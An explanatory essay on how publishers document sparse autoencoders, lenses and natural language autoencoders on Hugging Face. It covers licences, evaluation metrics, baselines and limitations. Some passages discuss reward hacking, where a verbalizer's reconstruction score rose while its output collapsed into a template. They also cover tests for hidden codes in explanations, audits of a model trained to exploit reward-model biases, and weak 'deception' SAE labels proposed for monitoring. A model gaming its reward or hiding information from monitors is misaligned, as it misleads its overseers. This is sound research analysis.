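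A release that omits the base model's revision may also omit whether the model was compressed. Publishers often release a compressed version of the same model, with each weight stored in fewer bits. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* documents this well by naming the official 4-bit version of the Inkling model as the one used for the fit.

Five of the twelve releases have no visible licence, so users can't be sure whether they may use or redistribute the files. senku21x's page displays an automatic warning from Hugging Face that the card's metadata, where a licence tag normally goes, is empty or missing. Licence terms can differ between tools that read the same family of models. solarkyle passes on Google's terms for lenses derived from Gemma, while McDougall and colleagues release Google's SAEs for Gemma under CC-BY-4.0, a permissive licence that asks for attribution. A DeepSeek model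 wrote the explanations used in AlexWortega's training, so DeepSeek's terms apply to those texts, a condition that other authors could easily miss.

After the revision, authors omit intended use more often than any other item, perhaps because it seems obvious. Qwen's card shows why it can matter. It lists applications such as controlling a model's output and sorting data, and it prohibits several harmful uses. It also gives practical advice about the tool's limits, stating that SAEs trained on a base model are usually reasonable for studying its later, post-trained versions, but it provides no measurement to support this.

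Limitations can also appear where few people would look, and where a program searching for a "Limitations" heading would miss them. AlexWortega reports under "Research notes" that one way of training the verbalizer made it produce the same template for every activation, while the reconstruction score still rose. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, which comes from an individual but has a similar name to Qwen's own suite, discloses in its list of files that the main SAEs reconstruct activations from the model's "thinking text" less well than an earlier set in the same repository.

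Longer model cards aren't necessarily more accurate. AlexWortega's card is the longest of the twelve, with dozens of sample outputs and a provenance section. But that section's link to the project's code leads to the repository of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and its citation of the NLA paper names the wrong lead author.

### Whether larger organisations document more

The cards from EleutherAI, Google and Qwen, the three best-known publishers in the table, include no evaluation results or limitations. All five cards that describe limitations come from personal accounts, although one of the five accompanies a conference paper. By contrast, Bhat and colleagues found that company documentation for ordinary models was more informative than the average card on Hugging Face. This selection is too small to support a general comparison, but it shows that well-known publishers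 do not always provide complete cards.

Money and hardware don't explain the differences either. Festyve fitted a lens for a small DeepSeek coding model overnight on a laptop. The lens's card, in *jspace-lenses* on Hugging Face, gives the number of prompts (40), the settings, the licence position and a comparison of the fitting code with a published lens. The Inkling lens needed two machines with eight high-end GPUs each for 18.6 hours. Its card records the fit in similar detail and reports that two halves of the data gave nearly the same lens, but it gives no licence, intended use or limitations. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, from the company Kroonen AI (2026), gives a full training recipe and a licence but no limitations. It also presents findings from a comparison with a second SAE that the company did not release, so readers cannot check them with the files provided.

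Documentation can also vary between files from the same publisher. EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x*, for a larger Llama model, has a short card that names the base model and the training text, about 8.5 billion tokens. Its configuration file has only six settings for the SAE's size and shape. The file lists the number of features as 0, which makes sense only to someone who knows that the code calculates the number from another setting. EleutherAI's *tuned-lens* is a 9.59 GB upload with no README in its file list.

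anicka's two releases for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct differ in a similar way. The NLA card has test scores by layer and a specific account of where the tool is weak. The card in anicka's *Jacobian lens for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct* names the dataset and the fitting script but gives neither the number of prompts nor a test result. Another lens for the same model, in a different *jspace-lenses* collection on Hugging Face, comes with a figure of 1,000 prompts. A person choosing between the two lenses can't compare them even on this basic point.

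Some cards may omit limitations partly because their publishers have somewhere else to document their work. Google has a technical paper, Qwen has a report and solarkyle has a GitHub repository, and none of their cards describes a limitation. But AlexWortega and anicka also refer readers to project repositories for more detail, and their cards still state limitations. The REINS-SAE card repeats the main figures from its paper and states what they do not establish.

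### The case for keeping detail in a paper or repository

Gemma Scope 2 is the best argument for a short card. The suite covers five model sizes in two versions each, with several types of tool and many dictionary sizes. Repeating the training data and test methods on every card would mean keeping ten copies correct. Google's landing page, *Gemma Scope 2*, instead refers readers to the technical paper for the full list of SAEs, so an author has to correct a mistake only once.

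The 4B card shows how copying text can introduce errors. A sentence meant to describe that repository instead names the 270-million-parameter model, apparently because the text was left over from a template. The loading example specifies layer 12, but the set covers only four layers. According to the table in McDougall and colleagues' paper, which is more reliable here than the card, these are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 for the 4B model, while layer 12 is one of the four for the 270M model. A user who copies the example will therefore request a file that should not be in the set.

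Test results often need more explanation than a card has room for. McDougall and colleagues measure how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction of an activation replaces the original. They report the number and length of the test sequences and which tokens they excluded, and they warn that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality. A reader who saw only the score on a card could easily mistake it for a measure of the SAE's overall quality.

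A long card is also harder to use. Most visitors want to load the file and choose the right version, and Google's card covers both within a page. AlexWortega's card gives the licence only after dozens of rows of sample outputs.

### The case for the card

Many users will read only the model card, which they see when downloading the file. The card is therefore most important for warnings about mistakes that produce no error message, because in a linked repository these warnings would mainly reach people who already suspected a problem. Four attempts at calculating the Olmo lenses were wrong, yet each returned plausible numbers. One attempt captured the activation entering a layer instead of the one leaving it, and the result still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published lens, close enough for the difference to look like random variation. The card lists the conventions for the calculation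 before the results, with an instruction to check them before comparing anything.

Some cards give equally urgent warnings about labels. The card for *gemma4_e2b_gf1_behaviorSAE_topk_k16_L10_bnb4bit*, an SAE trained on activations labelled "honest" and "deceptive", opens with a caveat that the labels came from role-play scenarios. For a related SAE, *gemma4_e2b_v4input_topk_k32_L25_bnb4bit*, a program assigned the labels by looking for keywords in the first 30 characters of each answer. A user who did not know this might believe that a feature detects deception when it detects the opening words of an answer.

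A paper may also include little about a particular file. McDougall and colleagues report interpretability scores and the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy for SAEs on the 1B model. Unless they note otherwise, they tested on text similar to Gemma 3's pretraining data. But Google finished training the SAEs for the instruction-tuned models on chats. Someone who downloads an SAE for the 4B chat model can't learn from the evaluation section how well it works on chats. An author who has to fill in an evaluation line on each card is more likely to notice such a gap, and can at least write that no result is available.

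The argument about copied text is strongest for a large suite. Most small releases have one file or a few, so there is little to copy. Even for a suite, a script could fill in the facts that differ between cards, such as the model's name and layers, from the same table the paper uses.

It makes sense for a card to include anything that changes how a person loads the file or interprets its output, and to link to the rest. Solshine's *gemma-4-e2b-nla-L23-ar-v0_0_1* roughly follows this approach: its card includes a warning against judging the NLA by comparing its scores with those of NLAs for other models, and refers readers to numbered parts of a findings file for more detail. Gemma Scope 2's card would need only three more sentences, on the training data, the available tests and the known errors, each citing the relevant section of the paper.

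The card is the fictional lens's only documentation, so strangers who download the lens have no access to information the hobbyist leaves out.

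## Reporting an evaluation that others can check

Seven of the twelve cards compared above give an evaluation result, but most of those results measure a proxy for what users care about, and a proxy score can rise while the tool gets worse. AlexWortega's card for the Qwen3-1.7B NLA is a useful example because it includes the formula, the sample size and an account of training runs that went wrong.

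### What a score of 0.353 measures

The card's main score is a fraction of variance explained (FVE). The test passes 200 held-out activations through the verbalizer and the reconstructor, and rescales the original and rebuilt vectors to the same length. It then computes the mean squared error (MSE) between them across their 2,048 numbers. The score is

FVE = 1 − MSE / 0.78

where 0.78 is the error from guessing the average activation every time. A score of 0 means the descriptions helped no more than that fixed guess, and a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

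The recommended version scored 0.353, so its error was (1 − 0.353) × 0.78, or about 0.505. With both vectors at the same length, the error depends only on the angle between them:

MSE = 2 × (1 − cosine similarity)

An error of 0.505 therefore corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about 0.75. A reader would probably think 0.35 was poor and 0.75 respectable, although both describe the same 200 reconstructions. The two scores differ because of the reference prediction.

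| Reference prediction | Error of the reference | Score for an error of 0.505 |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation, as on the card | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Average activation, stretched to full length | 1.06 | 0.52 |
| A vector at right angles to the original | 2 | 0.75 |

The middle row needs some explanation. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. If 0.78 is the error of the plain average, that average has about 0.47 of an activation's length, and stretching it to full length raises its error to 2 × (1 − 0.47), or 1.06. The card does not specify which version its author used. If 0.78 already belongs to the stretched average, the score against the plain average would be only about 0.20. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the plain average in their definition:

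FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E means the average over the test data.

People also differ in how they combine examples. The formula above divides one average by another, but some code computes a ratio for each activation and then averages the ratios. Suppose two activations both have a squared error of 1, and their squared distances from the average are 2 and 8. The first method gives 1 − 2/10, or 0.80, while the second gives 1 − (1/2 + 1/8)/2, or 0.69. Either method works for ranking tools if everyone uses the same one, but mixing numbers from both may lead a reader to rank them wrongly.

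The card gives no interval for its scores, but its samples allow a rough estimate. The cosine similarities it lists for one later version of the tool, on 20 phrases, have a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the 200 test activations vary by a similar amount, the 95% interval around an FVE of 0.353 extends about 0.02 in each direction. All 20 phrases are about Chinese politics, so the true spread could be quite different. Even so, the estimate suggests that a difference of 0.01 between two versions means little unless the author compares them activation by activation.

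### A higher score with worse explanations

The version that scored 0.353 was trained only on explanations written by a DeepSeek model. AlexWortega then tried to improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

| Training | FVE | Collapsed into a template, according to the card |
|---|---|---|
| Example explanations only | 0.353 | No |
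| Then rewarded for reconstruction alone | about 0.40 | Yes |
| Then a mixed reward (run F) | 0.382 | No |
| Then a mixed reward, with faster sampling (run G) | 0.362 | No |

The version with the highest FVE, which a user choosing by that score would have picked, was the least useful to read. It was trained with a reward for reconstruction alone, and in every such run the verbalizer's output converged on a fixed template built on phrases such as "Immediate semantic expectations".

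The card's explanation, that the reconstructor memorised the template, can't fully account for the score of 0.40. If the text were identical for every activation, the reconstructor would return the same vector each time. Under the plain-average definition, no single vector can beat the average activation, so the score would be zero or lower. The descriptions must therefore have differed in some way that the reconstructor could use, perhaps in the words that filled the template. They carried some information about the activation, but in a form that did not help a human reader.

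The mixed reward was an attempt to fix this. Half of it still depends on reconstruction error. The other half is contrastive and requires the vector rebuilt from a description to match its own activation better than it matches the others in the batch. This discourages the verbalizer from writing descriptions that would fit any activation.

AlexWortega also proposes a diagnostic for collapse. It takes a reconstructor's FVE score on the example explanations and subtracts the same reconstructor's score on the verbalizer's own text. In the version trained only on examples, the scores were 0.464 and 0.353, a gap of 0.111. The card gives a gap of about 0.05 to 0.11 for healthy runs and about zero for collapsed ones. The idea is that a reconstructor that has adapted to the template scores as well on the template as on a real explanation.

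This takes little compute and is worth reporting, but a gap near zero doesn't always indicate a problem. The gap would also close if the verbalizer had learned to write explanations as useful as the examples. A very large gap can indicate a different problem. An earlier version scored 0.363 with the example explanations and 0.053 with its own text, which suggests that its reconstructor worked but its verbalizer barely worked.

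Run G shows why someone should still read the output. The card marks it as not collapsed, yet all 20 of its sample explanations open with the same words, "Syntactic feature : The last token". They then name the last token and discuss its grammar. For a prompt about Tiananmen Square that ends in "the Chinese government", the explanation describes "government" as the object of the preposition "by", a word that does not appear in the prompt. Run G's explanations vary with the prompt, so calling it uncollapsed is defensible, but readers can't tell from the label how repetitive the explanations are. A count of how many explanations share their first five words would have been more informative.

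In the NLA paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that some early runs, before they introduced training on example summaries, degenerated into garbled text while FVE increased. They later tested for hidden codes by changing the explanations before reconstruction. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the meaning. Shortening each explanation to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, as expected when information is missing. Developers of a small tool could run the paraphrase test on a few hundred explanations. A large drop in FVE would show that the score depended on exact wording.

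Even without a collapse, FVE is a weak guide to how useful an NLA is. The paper compares NLAs for three Claude models on five tests with known answers. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training but did best on four of the five tests. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is hard to interpret because the three base models differ. Within each training run, the test results improved as FVE rose, but the quality of the writing declined.

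### Two scores for what seems to be one release

AlexWortega compares the small model's 0.353 with about 0.375 for Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and describes the small model as "within a hair" of it. That release is apparently *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, published on Hugging Face by the account kitft. But kitft's card reports 0.752, twice the figure AlexWortega gives. If that is the comparable figure, the small model's score is less than half the release's.

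The two scores have different names, which suggests different formulas. AlexWortega's card labels the 0.375 "FVE_meannorm" and defines its own version of that metric with the formula above. kitft's card uses "fve_nrm" without defining it. The paper linked from kitft's card defines FVE against the average activation, but neither the card nor the paper states that fve_nrm is the same quantity.

Different reference errors in the denominator could produce the whole gap between the two scores. A score of 0.752 means that the reconstruction error was 0.248 of the reference error, and a score of 0.375 means that it was 0.625. If the reconstruction error was the same in both cases, the first reference error was about 2.5 times the second (0.625 / 0.248).

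Stretching the average activation can't account for that much. If the average's length is a fraction r of an activation's length, the stretched average has an error of 2(1 − r) and the plain average has an error of 1 − r². Their ratio is 2 / (1 + r), which never exceeds 2.

The right-angle reference fits much better. If the 0.375 score used a reference error of 0.78, as in AlexWortega's own test, the reconstruction error would be 0.4875. Dividing that error by 2 instead of 0.78 gives a score of 0.756, close to kitft's 0.752. But the 0.78 comes from a different model and different activations, so the match may be a coincidence. This explanation would also mean that kitft used a reference that conflicts with the paper's definition.

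The training stage could also explain the two numbers. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an NLA typically scores 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from example summaries and before reinforcement learning. The finished NLAs they evaluate score 0.6 to 0.8. Their NLA for Gemma-3-27B went from 0.38 to 0.71. So even under a single definition, 0.375 would be normal for an unfinished NLA and 0.752 for a finished one.

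The evaluation data may also differ. kitft's figure was measured on the training set, which is half chats and half web text, and is reported without a held-out score. AlexWortega does not say what data the 0.375 was measured on.

We cannot tell from these sources which explanation is right. Someone could find out by running the released pair of models on a fixed set of texts and publishing the raw error with the error of each reference. Until then, these scores are not a sound basis for ranking the two NLAs.

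An author can avoid this confusion by stating the formula and the denominator's value in one line. Without the 0.78 on AlexWortega's card, readers could not convert the score back into an error.

For some scores, a reader can't begin such a calculation. *Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, andyx10's card for the small Qwen2.5-1.5B tool, reports that "content fidelity is low (0.242)" but does not define content fidelity. It could be a fraction of variance, a cosine similarity or the share of descriptions that a judge accepted. The card also gives no sample size and no score for a simple alternative.

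andyx10 does interpret the number candidly, calling the descriptions weak and sometimes unfaithful hints, and prints several bad outputs for readers to inspect. These help more than the 0.242 does. The same card with a confident adjective in place of "low" would have been misleading, and readers would have had no means of noticing.

### Better reconstruction and better features

Researchers have studied SAEs for longer than NLAs, so there are larger tests of whether the usual scores predict anything useful. An SAE's author normally reports how sparse its features are and how well it rebuilds activations. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) added other measures and applied eight evaluations to more than 200 SAEs. The SAEs differ in design, dictionary size, sparsity and training time, with other settings held constant.

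One of these measures detects a fault that training for sparsity encourages. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". When the "short" feature is active, the "starts with S" feature adds nothing, so the SAE can use fewer active features by leaving it off. The "starts with S" feature then works on most S-words but silently fails on a few. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption. It makes the SAE sparser without harming reconstruction, so the usual scores for sparsity and reconstruction can both miss it.

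In a March 2025 update, Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns its dictionary in nested levels from general to specific, did slightly worse than others on the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The researchers still rank it best on five of the eight measures, although in their more detailed text they describe it as best on four and nearly best on one. Its advantage was clearest with a dictionary of about 65,000 features and may disappear in smaller ones. Several designs meant to improve reconstruction were hard to tell apart on the other measures.

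The newer measures can also be misleading. In the first version of the benchmark, an older design called the ReLU SAE seemed to have little feature absorption. After the team improved the way they trained it, it had more absorption than any other design. They concluded that the earlier result came from many dead features, which never activate. A dead feature can't absorb anything, so a defective SAE had received a good score. Anyone who reports absorption should therefore also report the share of dead features.

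The choice of reference matters here as well. One common SAE score rescales the result of the test that McDougall and colleagues ran for Gemma Scope 2, in which the reconstruction replaces the real activation:

score = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H is the model's prediction loss, where lower is better. H_orig is the loss with the original activation, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss when the activation is replaced with zeros. Zeroing an activation usually raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. If the original loss is 2.5 and the loss with zeros is 12, an SAE that raises the loss to 2.9 still scores 0.96. An increase of 0.4 can mean that a language model has become much less capable, so the author should give the three losses as well as the ratio.

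### Whether readable features are useful features

Another common score measures how easy an SAE's features are to describe. A language model labels a feature, then uses the label to predict which other passages will activate the feature. An SAE gets a high interpretability score if these predictions are accurate.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this score predicts how well an SAE works for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations so that the model writes about the matching concept. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they tested 100 features on 10 writing instructions. They used five instructions to choose how strongly to steer and the other five to measure the result.

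A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. This prevents an SAE from scoring well by making the steered model repeat one word.

The researchers then compared the SAEs two at a time, across 4,005 pairs, to check whether the one with more interpretable features also steered better. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 if the two rankings always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 if they always disagree. The coefficient was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.159 to 0.419. This means the two scores agreed on about 65% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated scores.

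The link between interpretability and steering was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54. It was slightly negative in the two groups with the most active features, though each group had only 15 SAEs and this could be chance. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features that changed the model's next-word predictions most, steering improved by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, and the link disappeared. An interpretability score alone therefore gives users little information about steering.

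### What a stronger baseline changed

A baseline is the result from a simpler method on the same task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses strong baselines to test whether SAE features make better probes.

They collected 113 yes/no datasets, with labels such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each dataset, they picked the SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a simple classifier on those features. As baselines, they trained five ordinary methods directly on the activations.

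The researchers designed the comparison to match what a practitioner could do, which is to pick the method that does best on validation data and then use it on new data. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the available methods, and compared the results on a separate test set. Picking the best of many SAEs by test score would have given SAEs an unfair advantage, because with enough SAEs, some will score well by chance.

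With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they also tried as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

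An author who tests a feature only in English can report a near-perfect score for a feature that fails in French. One feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences, where the score is the probability that the feature ranks a random sentence with the phrase above a random sentence without it. On French translations the score fell to 0.64, and the feature did not activate on the French phrase at all.

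Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why an earlier study had found SAE probes slightly ahead. That study used features from every token in a passage, while theirs had used only the last token. SAE probes that used the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers let the SAE probes use every token, on 60 of the datasets, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the baselines a good way to use every token too. More than half of the apparent success had come from comparing SAE probes that used every token with baselines that used only the last one.

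### The dispute over steering

The case against using SAEs for steering rests largely on AxBench, a benchmark Wu and colleagues published in 2025. They concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, and that prompting the model to include a concept works far better than changing its activations.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated SAEs because it relied on poor feature labels, which a language model had written. They instead labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts by topic. If a feature was active often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others, they labelled it "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches from each site and removed features that had little effect on the model's output. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu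 and colleagues had used one strength for all.

On several of the sites, SAE steering of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with these labels came close to LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The result held in a layer the researchers had not used while tuning their method. When they tested 100 random features with the original labels, they got poor scores similar to those of Wu and colleagues, which supports their claim that labels and selection account for the improvement.

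Prompting, the simplest baseline, still outperformed SAEs, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The comparison with LoRA is also weak, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts, while their own set had only common topics that had passed their filters. Some of the gain may come from easier concepts, since prompting also improved with the new labels. But easier concepts probably do not explain all of it, because SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting when the test was only whether the text contained the concept.

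The probing study also contains evidence in favour of SAEs. One SAE feature appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences and conflicted with many of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences marked about a quarter of the labels as wrong. An ordinary classifier could find the same problem, but the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing is only one possible use of an SAE, and describe their work as one data point, not a verdict on the whole approach.

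In a test closer to real investigation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated agents various tools and asked them to find out why the model trained to exploit a reward model's biases behaved strangely. Access to an SAE did not reliably raise the agents' success rate, but an NLA did in most setups. The SAE was trained on general text, and earlier work had found that SAEs helped on this task when their training data included documents about the biases.

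The evidence against SAEs is strongest when a user already knows which concept to detect and has labelled examples. An ordinary probe is then usually as good or better. For steering, results depend heavily on how someone chooses and labels the features, and prompting remains hard to beat. Neither the detection work nor the steering work directly tests browsing features to find something unexpected, which is the use many hobbyists have in mind. An SAE's card should therefore state the task used for each result and the best simple method on that task.

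### An evaluation for the fictional lens

The hobbyist behind the fictional lens now tests it on 500 English questions that each need an unstated intermediate step, like the earlier question about the animal that spins webs. The word for that step is the target. The lens finds the target if the word is among its ten highest-ranked tokens at the end of the question, in one layer that the hobbyist chose using 50 other questions. None of these questions was among the 100 prompts used to fit the lens.

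The lens finds the target in 310 of the 500 questions (62%). The logit lens, a baseline that needs no fitting, finds it in 270 (54%). As a control, the hobbyist shuffles the targets so that each ranked list is scored against the target from another question. The lens then succeeds only 15 times (3%), so it is not succeeding just by listing common words.

The advantage over the logit lens is 8 percentage points. The hobbyist needs to know which questions each lens got right to find out how precise that figure is.

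| | Logit lens finds the target | Logit lens misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lens finds the target | 220 | 90 | 310 |
| New lens misses it | 50 | 140 | 190 |
| Total | 270 | 230 | 500 |

Only the 90 and the 50 distinguish the two lenses. Score each question +1 if only the new lens succeeds, −1 if only the logit lens does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the paired difference:

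(90 − 50) / 500 = 0.08

The average of the squared scores is (90 + 50) / 500 = 0.28, so the variance is 0.28 − 0.08² = 0.2736. The standard error is the square root of 0.2736 / 500, or about 0.0234. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.046, so the 95% interval for the difference is about 3.4 to 12.6 points. The new lens is probably better on questions like these, but the improvement could be small or fairly large.

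The interval for the difference depends on how often both lenses succeeded on the same cases, as well as on the totals. With the same totals of 310 and 270, it would run from 5.6 to 10.4 points if the logit lens had succeeded only where the new lens also did, and from about 0 to 16 if their successes had overlapped as little as possible. Reporting a separate interval for each lens can also mislead. These intervals run from 57.7% to 66.3% for the new lens and from 49.6% to 58.4% for the logit lens, and a reader who saw them overlap might wrongly conclude that there was no difference.

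The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If the hobbyist had written 25 questions and made 20 small variations of each, the resulting 500 would provide much less evidence than 500 independent questions, and the correct interval would probably be wider. The interval also applies only to this fitted lens, because another fit on different prompts could score differently.

The new lens also did slightly worse than the logit lens when the hobbyist counted only the top-ranked token, finding the target 140 times against 143. This result belongs on the card because a user who reads only the first token would not get the advantage that the lens has when ten tokens are counted.

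The evaluation block for the fictional card needs seven items:

| Item | Entry on the fictional card |
|---|---|
| Metric definition | Target word among the ten highest-ranked tokens, at the last token of the question, in one fixed layer |
| Data and split | English questions with one unstated step; 50 for choosing the layer, 500 others for the test; no overlap with the fitting prompts |
| Sample size | 500 questions |
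| Baseline | New lens 310, logit lens 270; both 220, only new lens 90, only logit lens 50 |
| Control | Targets shuffled between questions: 15 |
| Interval | New lens ahead by 8 points, 95% interval 3.4 to 12.6, paired by question |
| Tests that failed | No advantage when only the top-ranked token counts: 140 against 143 |

The hobbyist can also upload the questions and a results file with one row per question, showing the target and whether each lens found it. Anyone could then recompute the table in a few minutes or run a different lens on the same questions.

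## Stating failure modes and intended use

The evaluation block on the fictional card records that the lens found the target word in 310 of 500 questions, but it includes no guidance on handling the other 190. Suppose the hobbyist adds a one-sentence limitations section: "This lens is experimental and may produce inaccurate results." That is true of every lens anyone has fitted, so it doesn't help a user decide whether to trust a particular list of words. The cards for popular models have the same weakness. Liang and colleagues found that they include disclaimers more often than limitations of the model itself.

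### A form for a limitation

A useful limitation states the condition under which the tool fails, what goes wrong, how often it happened and in which test, how a user would notice, and what to do about it. The hobbyist already has the numbers to replace the disclaimer.

| Part | Entry on the fictional card |
|---|---|
| Condition | Looking for an unstated step in an English question, using the ten highest-ranked tokens at the end of the question |
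| What goes wrong | The word for that step is missing from the list |
| How often, in which test | 190 of 500 test questions (38%) |
| How a user would notice | Nothing in the list shows it, but the logit lens found the word in 50 of the 190 |
| What to do | Run the logit lens too, and do not treat a missing word as evidence that the model skipped the step |

The lens may not have caused all 190 misses, because on some questions the model may never have formed the word. The lens's own miss rate in this test is therefore at most 38%. Checking which questions the model answered correctly would help to separate the lens's failures from the model's.

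A second limitation is that even when the lens succeeds in this test, at least nine of the ten words it lists are not the target, and the hobbyist has not studied what they mean. The 62% measures how often a known word appears in the list. A user who picks a striking word from the list needs to know how often a listed word reflects something in the model's reasoning, which nobody has measured.

Authors can use the form even when they have no number to report. They would write "untested" in the third part of the fictional card's entry for French and suggest translating 50 of the questions as a first check.

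### Explanations that state falsehoods

NLAs produce sentences, so they can be wrong in ways that a list of words can't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on passages of ordinary text and examining the claims that a reader could check against each passage. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out each claim, judged whether the passage supported it, and classified it as being about a theme, a named entity or a specific detail such as a quotation. The researchers describe Haiku as a generally reliable judge, though it sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

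The explanations were right about themes more often than about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a later Alignment Forum post, gives the paper's rates as 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details. At 24%, a reader who noted five details would expect about one to be true.

Most of the false claims were related to the passage. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's output included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that the passage did not mention. Errors like that are easy to believe, so users need to check claims against the passage rather than rely on their memory of it.

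When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred across positions were more likely to be true. They also deleted claims one at a time before reconstruction. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average, but the results were too noisy to verify any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind is unlikely to reduce it.

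Small NLAs may be much less accurate. The Alignment Forum post describes an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with Anthropic's code on a fifth of the usual number of documents. Claude Opus 4.8 judged its claims on 1,000 new passages. During reinforcement learning, the share of claims that were true of the text fell from 21% to 7.6%, while FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70. The experimenters also started a second NLA on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. It finished with an FVE of 0.68, but only 0.7% of its claims were true.

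The 7.6% isn't comparable with the rates for Opus 4.6, which came from a different judge and were split by type of claim. It may also be too low, since a sample explanation from the ordinary NLA correctly identifies exercise as the subject and "exer" as the final fragment, and the post doesn't report checking the scores against human ratings. The comparison between the two Qwen NLAs is more reliable because the same judge scored both on the same passages.

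To reduce false claims, an informal experiment on one model, Qwen3.6-27B, added a reward for using names and numbers that appear in the source text. Over 800 training steps, the share of the explanations' names and numbers that appeared in the text rose from about 12% to 42%, with almost no change in FVE. The check matches only exact strings, so an explanation could earn the reward if it named the right person but made a false claim about what that person did.

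All these rates concern claims about text that the user can read. An NLA's card should therefore include a rate for each type of claim, name the judge, and note that no rate has been measured for claims about the model's reasoning.

### Labels that do not measure what they name

Someone looking for a lie detector might find *gemma4_e2b_gf1_behaviorSAE_topk_k16_L17_bnb4bit*, an SAE that the Hugging Face user Solshine trained on answers labelled "honest" and "deceptive". As with its layer-10 counterpart, the labels come from role-play, in which prompts gave the model a role such as a werewolf. A program labelled the answers by keyword, counting an answer as honest if it echoed the role and as deceptive if it drifted away from it.

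The card's sample answers show that an answer labelled deceptive need not be a lie. In one game, the model has the role of a slug. "I'm a Slug!" is listed as honest and "I'm a Snail" as deceptive. A small model could easily give the second answer by mistake, and the labelling doesn't require any intention to mislead.

Two language models agreed with the program on about 90% of the answers it had labelled. This suggests that the program applied its definition fairly consistently, but it can't show that the definition captures deception.

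The card says that the SAE actually distinguishes answers that keep the role from answers that drop it. The card's own evidence doesn't support even this narrower description. A probe using the SAE's features scored a balanced accuracy of 0.525 on 20 answers per class, where guessing would score 0.5. Solshine also trained the SAE, which has 136 live features, on only 38 activations. With more features than examples, it may have memorised the examples, so its explained variance of 0.994 is weak evidence of how well it would reconstruct activations from new text. The card lists the number of training activations among its quality figures, but it should list it as a limitation.

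Solshine trained a related SAE, *gemma4_e2b_v4input_topk_k32_L17_bnb4bit*, on trivia questions with neutral instructions, threats or instructions to lie. Its model card reports how far apart a feature puts two groups, apparently in standard deviations. The best separation was 7.81 between neutral and threatening prompts, but only 0.49 between honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt. A monitor built on these features might therefore react to a threat in the prompt, whether or not the model then lied.

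In the five-part form, the limitation for the role-play SAE would be that a "deceptive" score means at most that the model dropped its assigned role, and that a probe could not detect even this in 40 answers. The user could notice the problem by reading the sample answers. The best remedy is to rename the classes "kept role" and "dropped role", because people copy labels into charts and other datasets without the warning on the card.

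### Changed conditions

Solshine collected the activations for both SAEs while running the base model in 4-bit form, and states in the model cards that the results describe only this compressed version. Solshine's confidence that the SAEs will work in other conditions is high for the same compressed model on a different graphics card, medium for the uncompressed model and low for the instruction-tuned version. Solshine expects no transfer to a larger model in the family.

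These rankings are predictions, and the cards state that nobody has tested them. More usefully, the cards explain how to run the test. A user would put the same prompts through the uncompressed model, feed the activations to the SAE and compare its scores with the original ones. Solshine advises retraining if explained variance drops by more than 20% or the number of live features shifts by more than 50%. Solshine's graphics card had too little memory to run the test. Even if the SAE passed, a user would need to check that each feature responded to the same things as before.

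A change of language can break a feature that works almost perfectly in English, as Kantamneni and colleagues found with the phrase "living room".

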